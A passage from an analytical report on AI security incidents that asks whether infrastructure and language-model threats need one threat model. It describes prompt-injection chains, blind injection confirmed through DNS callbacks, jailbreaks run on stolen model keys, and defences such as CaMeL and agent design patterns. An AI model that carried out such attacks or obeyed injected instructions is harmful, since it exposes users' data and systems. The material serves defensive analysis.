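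The third target was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The attacker probably used a flaw that bypassed the login, then created a workflow that opened a command line. This gave the attacker access to the settings of other programs on the machine, where companies often keep secrets. The attacker also installed mining software and later stored the collected data inside Kestra, which left fewer files for an investigator to find. Microsoft does not describe an attacker changing an AI system's answers in any of the three cases.

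Attackers can also tamper with the gateway before a company installs it, as someone did in October 2026 with version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes added credential-stealing code that ran whenever Python started on the machine. Administrators who updated quickly to protect against the flaws above could therefore have installed the tampered version.

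*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted the default master key or required no key. With a working key, an attacker could run code on the server through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are checks that administrators write to screen prompts and answers. A feature meant to control the model could therefore give an attacker access to the infrastructure. Researchers found this weakness, and it is not a recorded attack.

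### What attackers did to decoys

For a 90-day study, Wiz ran honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. The honeypots imitated LiteLLM, the vector store ChromaDB and several popular tools for building agents and running models. Some attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to launch mining software, then sent back the reply a genuine tool would have given, so that the connection test appeared to succeed. Others tried to exploit a flaw that made LiteLLM accept any login token, even a single letter.

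These attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key wasn't in any file on the decoys, so they extracted it from the running program's memory. On decoys that accepted the default key, they asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks this helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model themselves or move on. One attacker hid mining software in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

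Zenity, another security company, also ran decoys. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day the fix was released. Attackers used the hijacked decoys to attack other targets and run their own operations.

Wiz also recorded what it calls blind prompt injection, in which the attacker sends an agent text telling it to run a command but can't see the result. The command therefore makes the machine look up a domain name handled by the attacker's server. If the lookup arrives, the attacker knows the agent ran the command, and a code in the name identifies the target. The attacker then has the machine download more commands from a text-sharing site, which keeps them out of the application's logs. Successful attacks ended with the attacker installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

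Wiz saw the commands that ran and the lookups they made, but not the prompts, so it inferred a likely prompt from published examples. An ordinary flaw that lets an attacker run commands in the same software might leave similar traces, so prompt injection is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed. If the guess is right, these were hostile attacks that crossed from the model into the server, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the path claim. The attackers would also have changed a model's behaviour, but only long enough to take control of the machine.

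### The October 2026 break-ins

A wave of break-ins in October 2026 affected companies that host software and AI models for developers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted at least nine companies that had disclosed incidents by 30 October, and added three more over the next few days. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies disclosed twenty related incidents between the first article's publication and 23 November.

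All the public reports describe attackers searching for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. The attackers got in by different routes. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their incidents to credentials attackers had obtained. Railway suspected a weakness in the system that builds its customers' software, Warp suggested a supplier was the cause, and OpenCode blamed an old system.

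A hosting platform holds these settings for thousands of other companies' programs. Someone who runs an assistant on one may store the assistant's model key, database password and anything else it needs there. According to one report on social media, thieves used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Read and McCarthy caution that public information about the damage is anecdotal and that most of the affected companies had released few technical details. Zeabur, however, is closing because of the incident.

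Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of attacks by groups of AI agents. McCarthy and Ramati describe one such campaign, which they connect, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations. In one successful intrusion, the attacker used stolen credentials to access private code, moved from there into the victim's cloud account, and collected more secrets at each step. The campaign used ARTEX, an openly available framework for AI-driven attacks, or something derived from it. ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions and many unrelated users, so finding traces of it doesn't show that one group carried out all the attacks. The attackers' use of AI in these break-ins also doesn't show whether anyone had manipulated the victims' models.

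### What happens to a stolen key

Wiz tracked the use of two companies' keys after attackers stole them from one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested keys from several organisations in a one-minute sweep. The same small program then made between 14 and 120 requests a day with each of the two keys, about a minute apart, apparently to check that they still worked.

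Read and McCarthy report that four days after the first test of one key, someone sent one request to each of many models from different companies to see which the key could use. Heavy use began a few hours later, and the attacker made about 800,000 requests in the thirty hours before the key stopped working. About 90% of them succeeded, and three quarters of those went to versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The key's permissions let the attacker spread requests across cloud regions, so only about 6% hit rate limits. A key restricted to one region and a few models would have been worth much less to the attacker.

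Security researchers call this theft of model access LLMjacking. Wiz recorded a 2024 campaign that made about 75,000 successful requests over 48 hours, apparently to supply a character role-play website. The 2026 attacker averaged about 24,000 successful requests an hour, roughly fifteen times the 2024 rate. The two cases show how much an attacker can now use before anyone cancels the key, though they aren't enough to show a trend.

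The attackers in 2024 also used jailbreak prompts to get sexual and violent material that the models would normally refuse to write. This AI security failure followed an ordinary theft of access. It affected only the attackers' conversations, so the victim's employees would have noticed nothing unusual in the answers they received.

Stolen access is easy to sell because brokers already trade in it. Demand also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. OpenCode and CommandCode both attributed their incidents to attempts at distillation. A buyer who wants these answers has no reason to tamper with the model, since altered answers would make the training data worse.

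### From Fireworks to Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, relied partly on Fireworks to run the models for its assistant, Notion AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second incident at Fireworks exposed customer data and some Notion AI chats.

An employee who uses an enterprise AI assistant may never have heard of the company that runs the model. Even if the employer has set every document permission correctly, those permissions don't apply to document passages that end up in the model provider's records.

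Deleting prompts immediately after use would prevent only some data theft. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker who got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. On 8 November the attacker could have watched users' requests while the server was processing them, including requests in its confidential mode. The attacker also took account details for about 100 people and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents, and could also read logs containing two customers' keys.

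### Planted secrets in two million prompts

Customers usually learn that a provider has leaked their prompts only if the provider finds out and tells them. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, tested for leaks from the outside by planting secrets in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that these secrets revealed three breached providers and several other ways in which prompts leaked.

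The team sent prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went into one prompt, to one provider, and Dragos never used it again. Some secrets were keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, and others were passwords, unique web addresses or references to private code. They all led to systems where Dragos could see any attempt to use them.

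Suppose the team sends a key to provider B on 28 October and a stranger tries it on 29 October. The team can look up the key to learn which prompt leaked, which provider received it, and that the leak happened within a day. If strangers also try many other keys sent during the same hour, someone was probably copying all the provider's traffic then.

The method cannot detect an intruder who copies a prompt but never tries the secret, so the three breaches are a minimum. If a request passes through several companies that can each read all of it, the secret identifies the route but not necessarily the company that leaked it. A visit to a planted web address is also weaker evidence than an attempt to use a key, because some companies' software opens links automatically.

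*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July and that none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The attackers tested some of the keys within hours, then used them to search for more credentials and try to create accounts for themselves. The same servers handled real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

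At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which asks the provider not to store the prompt or answer after processing it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by the community site anoni.net, also describes leaks that required no break-in. On one marketplace, each request goes to whichever reseller offers the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. Some resellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried the planted passwords by hand. Dragos did not name the marketplace.

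Dragos also found that systems at one Chinese AI lab had opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, later said its security monitoring had extracted and stored addresses from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax disabled this on the routes it had confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that outsiders had seen prompts or answers. The customer's privacy setting had therefore failed here too, possibly without any data being stolen.

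On 22 November, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself and that the company had notified all customers who might be affected. The company plans to plant secrets of its own regularly and to require evidence before it restores the label. It did not name the removed providers or say whether they were the three that Dragos found breached.

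Together AI, one of the providers on OpenRouter's list of public notices, had published its own explanation the day before. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's AI coding agent mistakenly put a credential into public code. The credential gave access to a private collection of customers' prompts that Together AI had gathered for testing. An outsider downloaded the collection, which contained five of the researchers' planted secrets. Nobody had attacked the coding agent, so its mistake was an AI safety problem in the sense used earlier, and the theft that followed was an infrastructure failure.

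### Credentials, computing and text

The table includes confirmed intrusions and attacks on decoys. "None known" means there is no public evidence of a change, though one may have occurred.

| Case | Way in | What attackers took or used | Change to a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | Attacks on a database that can hold keys; no confirmed theft known | None known |
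| LiteLLM gateway (Microsoft) | Probably two flaws that together let outsiders run commands | Provider keys, issued keys, model settings, computing power | None known |
| RAGFlow (Microsoft) | Exposed application; exact flaw unknown | Provider keys as administrators entered them | None known |
| Kestra (Microsoft) | Probably a login bypass | Secrets, computing power | None known |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Tampered release | Credentials | None known |
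| LiteLLM decoys (Wiz) | Command injection, default keys, a login flaw | Master keys, computing power | None known |
| Agent decoys (Wiz) | Probably prompt injection | Control of the machine, computing power | Probably: agents ran attackers' commands |
| Role-play campaign, 2024 | Hijacked access to cloud models | Model use | Jailbreaks, in the attackers' own conversations |
| October 2026 platforms | Mostly credentials; also suppliers, old systems and build systems | Stored secrets, then model use | None known |
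| Fireworks and Notion | Second incident at Fireworks | Customer data, chat transcripts | None known |
| NEAR AI | Flaw in SGLang | Account details, agents' histories and settings, keys | None known |
| Three providers (Dragos) | Not public | Prompts, and the keys in them | Not tested |
| Resellers (Dragos) | None needed: they handled the requests | Prompts, and the passwords in them | Not tested |
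| Together AI | Credential in public code | Stored prompt samples | None known |

Credentials appear in most rows, often because attackers used one theft to carry out the next. Attackers who took text often searched it for keys. The people who tried Dragos's secrets had found them among ordinary prompts, presumably with software that looks for strings formatted like keys. Some attackers may want the prompts themselves, since a company's questions can reveal its plans, but the experiment could not detect anyone who only read them.

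The intrusions into LiteLLM and RAGFlow are the best evidence that attackers preferred keys to control of a model. In both, the attacker could run code in software that passes prompts to a model. The RAGFlow attacker rewrote part of the application and could probably have made it add a false passage to every answer about a certain company, but the new code only copied keys. Microsoft recovered enough of the attackers' commands to reconstruct what they did, so the evidence in these cases isn't only a lack of user complaints.

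Attackers make this choice largely because a stolen key is easier to profit from than a false answer. They can test a key in seconds and sell it to someone who knows nothing about the victim. To profit from a false answer, they have to know who will ask the question, what that person will do with the answer, and how to benefit from it. That is a lot of work for someone attacking thousands of servers at once, but it might be worthwhile for a competitor, a foreign government or a fraudster who wants an employee to pay the wrong account.

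Some people want to change what a model says. The person who edited Grok's prompt had a political message, and the Haiou bundle advertised an AI gateway. Neither case is in the table, because the Grok edit was apparently made by an insider and the Haiou bundle may depend on users installing it themselves. Still, they show that attackers can aim to control a model when they want to influence many people.

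### What the record is likely to miss

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection for AI systems and cloud accounts. Microsoft chose three intrusions to describe and does not say how many others it investigated. Wiz's report on the October break-ins follows keys in cloud accounts because that is where Wiz can see them. Neither company had an obvious reason to hide attacks that changed an AI system's answers, which would have made a more striking story. But they could have missed such attacks, because their tools are better at finding suspicious programs than misleading sentences.

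Most of Microsoft's evidence came from endpoint telemetry, a record of the programs, files and network connections on a machine. It is good for detecting mining software, and it captured the commands that copied LiteLLM's database, but it would probably miss an edit to a stored system prompt.

Victims also have more trouble noticing altered answers than stolen computing power. Mining slows a machine down, and 800,000 model requests appear on a bill. A false answer adds nothing to the bill, and an employee who spots it may assume that the model made an ordinary mistake. Even a small difference in how often victims notice each kind of attack can distort the record, and this difference could be large. Suppose attackers steal keys from 900 companies and alter the model's answers at 100 others. If victims discover half of the thefts but only 2% of the alterations, the record will contain 450 thefts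 and 2 alterations, so alterations will make up less than half a percent of recorded attacks even though they were a tenth of all attacks.

Attacks on honeypots don't go unnoticed, because researchers record everything that happens on them. But a honeypot has no employees who rely on its answers and no real contracts in its vector store. It mostly attracts people who want keys and computing power, and many of the visits come from programs that scan the whole internet. Someone who wanted to mislead a particular bank would attack that bank instead. Wiz's study is therefore good evidence of what happens to an unprotected AI server on the internet, but poor evidence of what a patient attacker would do inside a company.

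The Dragos experiment has a similar bias. Its bait was credentials and links, so it could show that someone had read a prompt but not whether anyone had changed the reply. Testing for changed replies is harder because a model can answer the same question in different words each time. Researchers could ask questions with fixed answers, such as a supplier's payment details from a planted document, and check that the replies give those details unaltered. That test would still miss an attacker who changed answers for only one customer.

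Disclosure rules may add to the imbalance, because companies often have a legal duty to report a loss of personal data but may have none to report an unexplained edit to a prompt. Investigators could correct some of this by comparing prompts, indexed documents and gateway routes with trusted copies after every intrusion and publishing the result, even when nothing had changed. No such comparison is public for most of the cases in the table.

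## What is the case for one threat model?

Records of attacks rarely include the threat model the defenders had written beforehand, so the case for a single threat model depends mostly on argument. Supporters point out that attacks cross between infrastructure and model, that many controls protect both, and that divided teams leave some components without an owner. These points support the path claim. Only one common argument, that most weaknesses in AI products are ordinary ones, bears on the sufficiency claim, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

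### Attacks that cross the boundary

Suppose a web team and an AI team each review the same assistant. The web team finds that an internal service answers any program on the company's network, and rates the risk as low because outsiders can't reach it. The AI team finds that a planted document can make the model request an odd web address, and rates the risk as low because the request contains nothing secret. Each rating is reasonable on its own, but an outsider could combine the two flaws by planting a document that makes the model send a request to the internal service.

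An attacker can combine steps from the AI team's threat model and the infrastructure team's in any sequence. However thorough the AI team is, if it studies only its own model, it will miss every attack that needs a step found only in the infrastructure team's.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, make this argument from experience. They belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. In their view, tests aimed only at the model may find problems that don't matter in the finished product, while tests that ignore input filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss important ones. One of their operations went as follows:

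1. The testers wrote prompt injections in a language with little training data and used them to discover the names of internal functions.
2. They used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions.
3. They ran the script and extracted users' private data.

Someone who reviewed only the model would have seen it reveal some function names and write a short program, which coding assistants routinely do. The paper doesn't say whether separate teams had already reviewed this product and missed the attack path, so it shows that the path existed but not that two threat models would have missed it.

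The best objection is that two teams can work separately if each treats anything from the other as hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in that input. An infrastructure team that followed this advice would require a login for the internal service even if it didn't understand prompt injection.

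Few companies could be that strict throughout, though, because an assistant would be of little use if it had no more access than the outsiders whose text it reads, so teams make exceptions. The web team lets the assistant open the contract register because the AI team reports that the model resists planted instructions, and the AI team trusts the system prompt because it believes only administrators can edit it. Each exception depends on a fact about the other team's side, which somebody has to check. This seems to me a stronger reason for joint work than the existence of attacks that cross from one side to the other.

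### Controls that protect both

Many familiar controls limit the damage from an ordinary intruder and from someone who has steered the model.

| Control | Against an ordinary intruder | Against someone steering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A stolen password opens fewer records | The model has fewer tools to misuse |
| Authentication | Strangers can't open the database | Strangers can't edit prompts or pose as a user |
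| Tenant separation | One customer can't read another's files | One customer's planted text can't reach another's answers |
| Outbound limits | Stolen files have fewer ways out | The model can't send data to an address the attacker chose |

Red Hat, a business software company, says AI security looks much like traditional IT security applied to new kinds of system. It advises companies to extend their existing methods, such as secure development, supplier checks and monitoring, and to include AI risks in their current security programme.

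Shared controls support the path claim because an infrastructure control can stop a steered model only if the attack has to pass through the infrastructure. They also affect spending. Suppose a web team considers blocking the assistant's server from contacting unlisted sites. The team decides against the block because it would break link previews and the team thinks a break-in is unlikely. It doesn't consult the AI team, which worries about planted documents and would have valued the block much more highly.

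Controls can also conflict. An AI team may want to keep every prompt so that it can investigate injections later, but the stored prompts give a thief more to steal, as Together AI's collection did. Teams working from separate threat models could choose opposite settings for the same log.

Still, a shared control doesn't require a shared threat model. Sprinklers limit the damage from both arson and faulty wiring, but police and electricians can assess those risks separately. A company could likewise keep two lists of threats and one list of controls. I think this objection succeeds for cheap, routine controls such as logins. It is weaker for controls that cost money or break features, because someone has to add up their benefits across both lists.

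Red Hat doesn't think existing methods cover everything either. It recommends separate tools, such as repeated testing of the model's output, for biased, false or toxic answers.

### Components without an owner

A threat model can also omit a component because nobody is responsible for it. An infrastructure team may regard the AI gateway as part of the AI product, while the AI team regards it as just another server. If each team reviews only what it owns, neither reviews the gateway, however skilled they are.

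Surveys suggest that companies disagree about who should be in charge of AI and its security. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, found that 28% of respondents held the board or executives ultimately responsible for AI, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer (CISO). Another 20% didn't know. Acuvity, which sells AI security software, surveyed companies about who led AI security. Chief information officers did at 29% of companies, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%, according to Security Magazine.

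These figures don't show that any component lacks an owner. If the information officer is in charge at one company and the CISO at another, responsibility may be clear at both. The people who answered "don't know" may just not work closely with whoever does.

ISACA's questions about emergencies are more relevant. In its poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly. After a break-in like the one at Lilli, someone has to decide whether to take the assistant offline and warn employees about its recent answers. A company without a shutdown process may not have decided who makes that decision.

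In a survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026, 74% of the optimists said their company had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists (Security Today, 2026). The gap is large enough that it probably isn't chance, even in a small survey. But it concerns how safe CISOs feel, not how many attacks succeed, and a well-run company might have both clear ownership and an optimistic CISO without one causing the other. IANS, which advises security executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them, published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*).

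To solve the ownership problem, Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice, suggests that CISOs can help establish named owners and decision rights even for risks outside the security function. On this view, a company needs a list naming an owner for every component, and the two teams can keep writing separate threat models. I find this persuasive, but nobody can check that the list is complete without a diagram of the whole system, which is also where Howard's method of threat modelling starts. The teams would need to share at least that diagram.

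### Are most of the flaws ordinary?

If nearly all the flaws in AI products are ordinary and ordinary security methods can fix them, those methods should make the products nearly secure. Red Hat comes close to arguing this. It points out that servers, programming interfaces and other non-AI parts often make up most of an AI system, and says a company's existing skills and tools can cover most of the risks. The Lilli test and the break-ins at LiteLLM gateways fit this view.

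The Microsoft red team's paper, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, doesn't count the weaknesses the team found, though the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One chart shows what share of each year's operations looked for safety problems and what share looked for security problems, and another shows what kinds of product the team tested. Neither shows how many problems the operations found.

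The paper's five case studies don't suggest an ordinary majority either:

- a model that obeyed harmful instructions written on an image after refusing them as text
- a model that the team connected to speech software to automate scams
- a chatbot's replies to a user in distress
- gender bias in an image generator
- server-side request forgery in a video-processing application

Of the five cases, only the video application had an ordinary software flaw. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a malicious video file could make the service contact internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without changing the model. The team picked these cases to illustrate lessons, so one in five isn't a usable estimate of how common such flaws are.

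Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack on encrypted chats with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encryption hid the words of an answer but not the length of each token, so an eavesdropper could reconstruct much of the text from the lengths. Again the model had no flaw, and the fix was a better way to send the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues use such examples to argue that discussions of AI security often overlook ordinary vulnerabilities. They want testers to look for both ordinary and AI-specific vulnerabilities, which doesn't imply that either kind dominates.

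Even a reliable count would not establish the sufficiency claim. Suppose reviewers find 100 flaws in an assistant, 95 of them ordinary, and the company repairs all 95. If one of the remaining five is that the model obeys instructions in outside email, an attacker needs only that one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think defences can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. They hope prompt injection will become much less dangerous, as layers of defence have done for the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a serious problem in the early 2000s. That would support the weaker version of the sufficiency claim, in which an attacker can still steer the model but gains very little.

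The argument does justify doing some security work first. A company whose gateway accepts the default key, for example, should change the key before it pays for a study of jailbreaks.

### Cheap, fast attackers

Companies tolerate many small flaws because finding them and combining them into an attack has usually taken a skilled person a lot of time. AI agents are removing that protection. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency says attackers' agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. An agent can now find in minutes an unprotected interface that might have gone unnoticed for years.

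None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the NCSC thinks established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, they also got in by basic means in most cases, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

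On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published results from testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none.

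| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides joining known flaws, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks.

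Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the other conditions. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would. Zero Energy had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

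The missing staff may matter most for now, since the NCSC describes current attack agents as noisy and easy to detect. Safeguards are less reassuring, because criminals can use models that anyone can download and modify. In a separate report, the AI Security Institute found that these models trailed the leading ones in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It couldn't say whether they would match the most recent jumps.

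Results are more modest in tests on real software and hardware products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

All of this makes repairs more urgent, but it isn't evidence that infrastructure security and AI security have converged. At Zero Energy, the AI attacked a company's IT network and nobody had to manipulate a model to get in, so a company that had never installed an AI assistant would face the same danger.

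If anything, the result counts against the sufficiency claim. Thesis9 reports that the network followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling and an expert review of the design, yet both Astra models broke in on every run they completed. It isn't a clean counterexample, because monitoring is also a standard practice and nobody was monitoring.

Speed strengthens the argument about attacks that cross between infrastructure and AI. An agent that tries everything it can reach may try the assistant's chat box as well as its search endpoint, so a company can't count on attackers to specialise the way its own teams do. This is still a prediction, because the attacks the NCSC describes mostly exploit familiar weaknesses.

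### Is "single attack surface" a sales phrase?

Much of the writing in favour of a single threat model comes from companies that sell combined security products, so "single attack surface" may be a marketing phrase rather than a description of a real problem.

*When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, an article by the security company Darktrace on KBI.Media, concludes that AI platforms are becoming part of "the same attack surface" as the rest of the cloud. On 12 June 2026, Darktrace saw a customer's LiteLLM gateway server contacting a cryptocurrency-mining service. The server had accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, and Darktrace couldn't confirm how the attacker got in. The next day, a user account tried and failed to list and use the customer's AI models, but Darktrace found no firm link between the two events. The case shows only that attackers can break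 into an AI gateway's server, as they can any other server.

Soldjalali (2026), in *How to Secure AI and Find the Gaps in Your Security Operations*, also writes for Darktrace. The article sensibly argues that attackers succeed by moving through gaps between systems faster than defenders can connect what they see, but it soon turns to "the case for a platform approach". One of its examples is a phishing attack over LinkedIn that bypassed email controls and later appeared as odd behaviour in cloud software. That gap is between two ordinary systems and doesn't involve AI. A product that combines alerts may well help a team notice such an attack in progress, but a threat model is supposed to identify the route before anyone uses it.

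The opposite view also serves commercial interests, since a company that sells a separate defence against prompt injection benefits if customers believe that AI security is a new field. A fairer test of an argument is whether it gives customers something useful to do even if they buy nothing.

The argument from crossing attacks is strong because two teams can use one diagram to trace an outsider's text through the system. Its evidence also goes beyond vendors' claims, since Microsoft had to fix EchoLeak. The argument from shared controls is sound too, because most companies already have logins, permissions and firewalls. The ownership argument supports only the modest step of naming an owner for each component, and the surveys don't show how often one is missing. The argument from ordinary flaws still helps a company decide what to repair first, but it doesn't justify a seller's promise that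 secure infrastructure makes an assistant secure.

Soldjalali offers a free test, in which a company gives an analyst one hour to reconstruct an incident from the first entry to the data leaving. If the analyst spends more than half the hour combining exports from different tools, the company has a problem with its investigations, whatever it decides to buy.

The threat model would also need to include a combined product itself. The product needs access to email, cloud accounts and AI services to connect events across them, so an intruder who took it over might get much of that access. Attackers already target AI gateways for the same reason.

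## Why might AI security need a threat model of its own?

Supporters of a separate threat model start from the fact that logins, permissions and outbound limits reduce what an attacker gains by steering a model but don't stop the steering. They argue that language models fail in ways infrastructure engineers aren't used to looking for, so a merged threat model would leave those failures out or describe them as more familiar problems.

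### Instructions and data in one stream

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by keeping commands apart from data. David C points out that other old flaws, such as cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, also happen when a machine runs data as instructions, and that their fixes similarly enforce the separation. Some ARM processors, for example, tag each piece of memory with its purpose.

Engineers can't put a boundary between instructions and data inside a language model, because the model processes the operator's instructions and the supplier's contract as one sequence of tokens. Researchers try to detect injected instructions, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark the data in the prompt. David C objects that all three methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. The methods make an attack less likely to work, but David C advises buyers to distrust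 any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. The compiler that overwrote the billing records, for instance, could check whether the user may write to that file. Nobody can add such a check inside a language model, so the threat remains however well the team works. The team has to assume that an attacker may be able to directly use every tool the model can call. If the company can't accept the remaining risk, David C says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

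Sources disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) states that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible. A reader commented that this may be true only of models that read a single stream, and that other designs seem possible. David C says only that the problem may never be fully fixed. A company choosing a product today can ignore the disagreement, since current models don't enforce the boundary.

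### Putting the boundary outside the model

The reply to this argument is that a system can be safe to use even if its model isn't. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

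| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The assistant can't use anything it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Planted text can change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something as limited as yes or no | A document can get itself wrongly counted |
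| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | The second model can return a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Planted text can change the data passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Instructions in whatever text remains |

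The patterns work by limiting what agents can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while both the agents and their defences depend on current models.

Some restrictions can be proven to work. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. Suppose an assistant sends its user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by tricking it into sending them, because asking for a meeting would have worked. But an email that makes the assistant send a password reset code is a real attack, because the twin would never send one.

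Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if the surrounding software withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the model first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The computer-checked proof is about 31,600 lines long. It assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret, and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It doesn't cover attacks that make an agent do damage without leaking anything.

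An assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to it. Dongol notes that software that refused every request would also pass the test, so a team has to measure completed tasks separately.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the design mentioned earlier, lets an agent keep its tools by fixing in advance how it will use them. It follows the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find the notice period in a supplier's contract and email it to the head of purchasing:

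1. A planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the contract. It writes a short program to fetch the contract, extract the notice period and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the contract.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the contract and returns the notice period.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call it checks the values against the company's policies, such as a ban on sending private data to outsiders.
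5. If the check passes, the interpreter sends the email.

The contract might contain an instruction to send the company's price list to a rival. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model can't send anything, and no line in the program would send the list. The supplier can still make the model report a notice period of ten days when the agreed period is ninety.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. In each test, one agent handed work to several others, and every agent ran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off.

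| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
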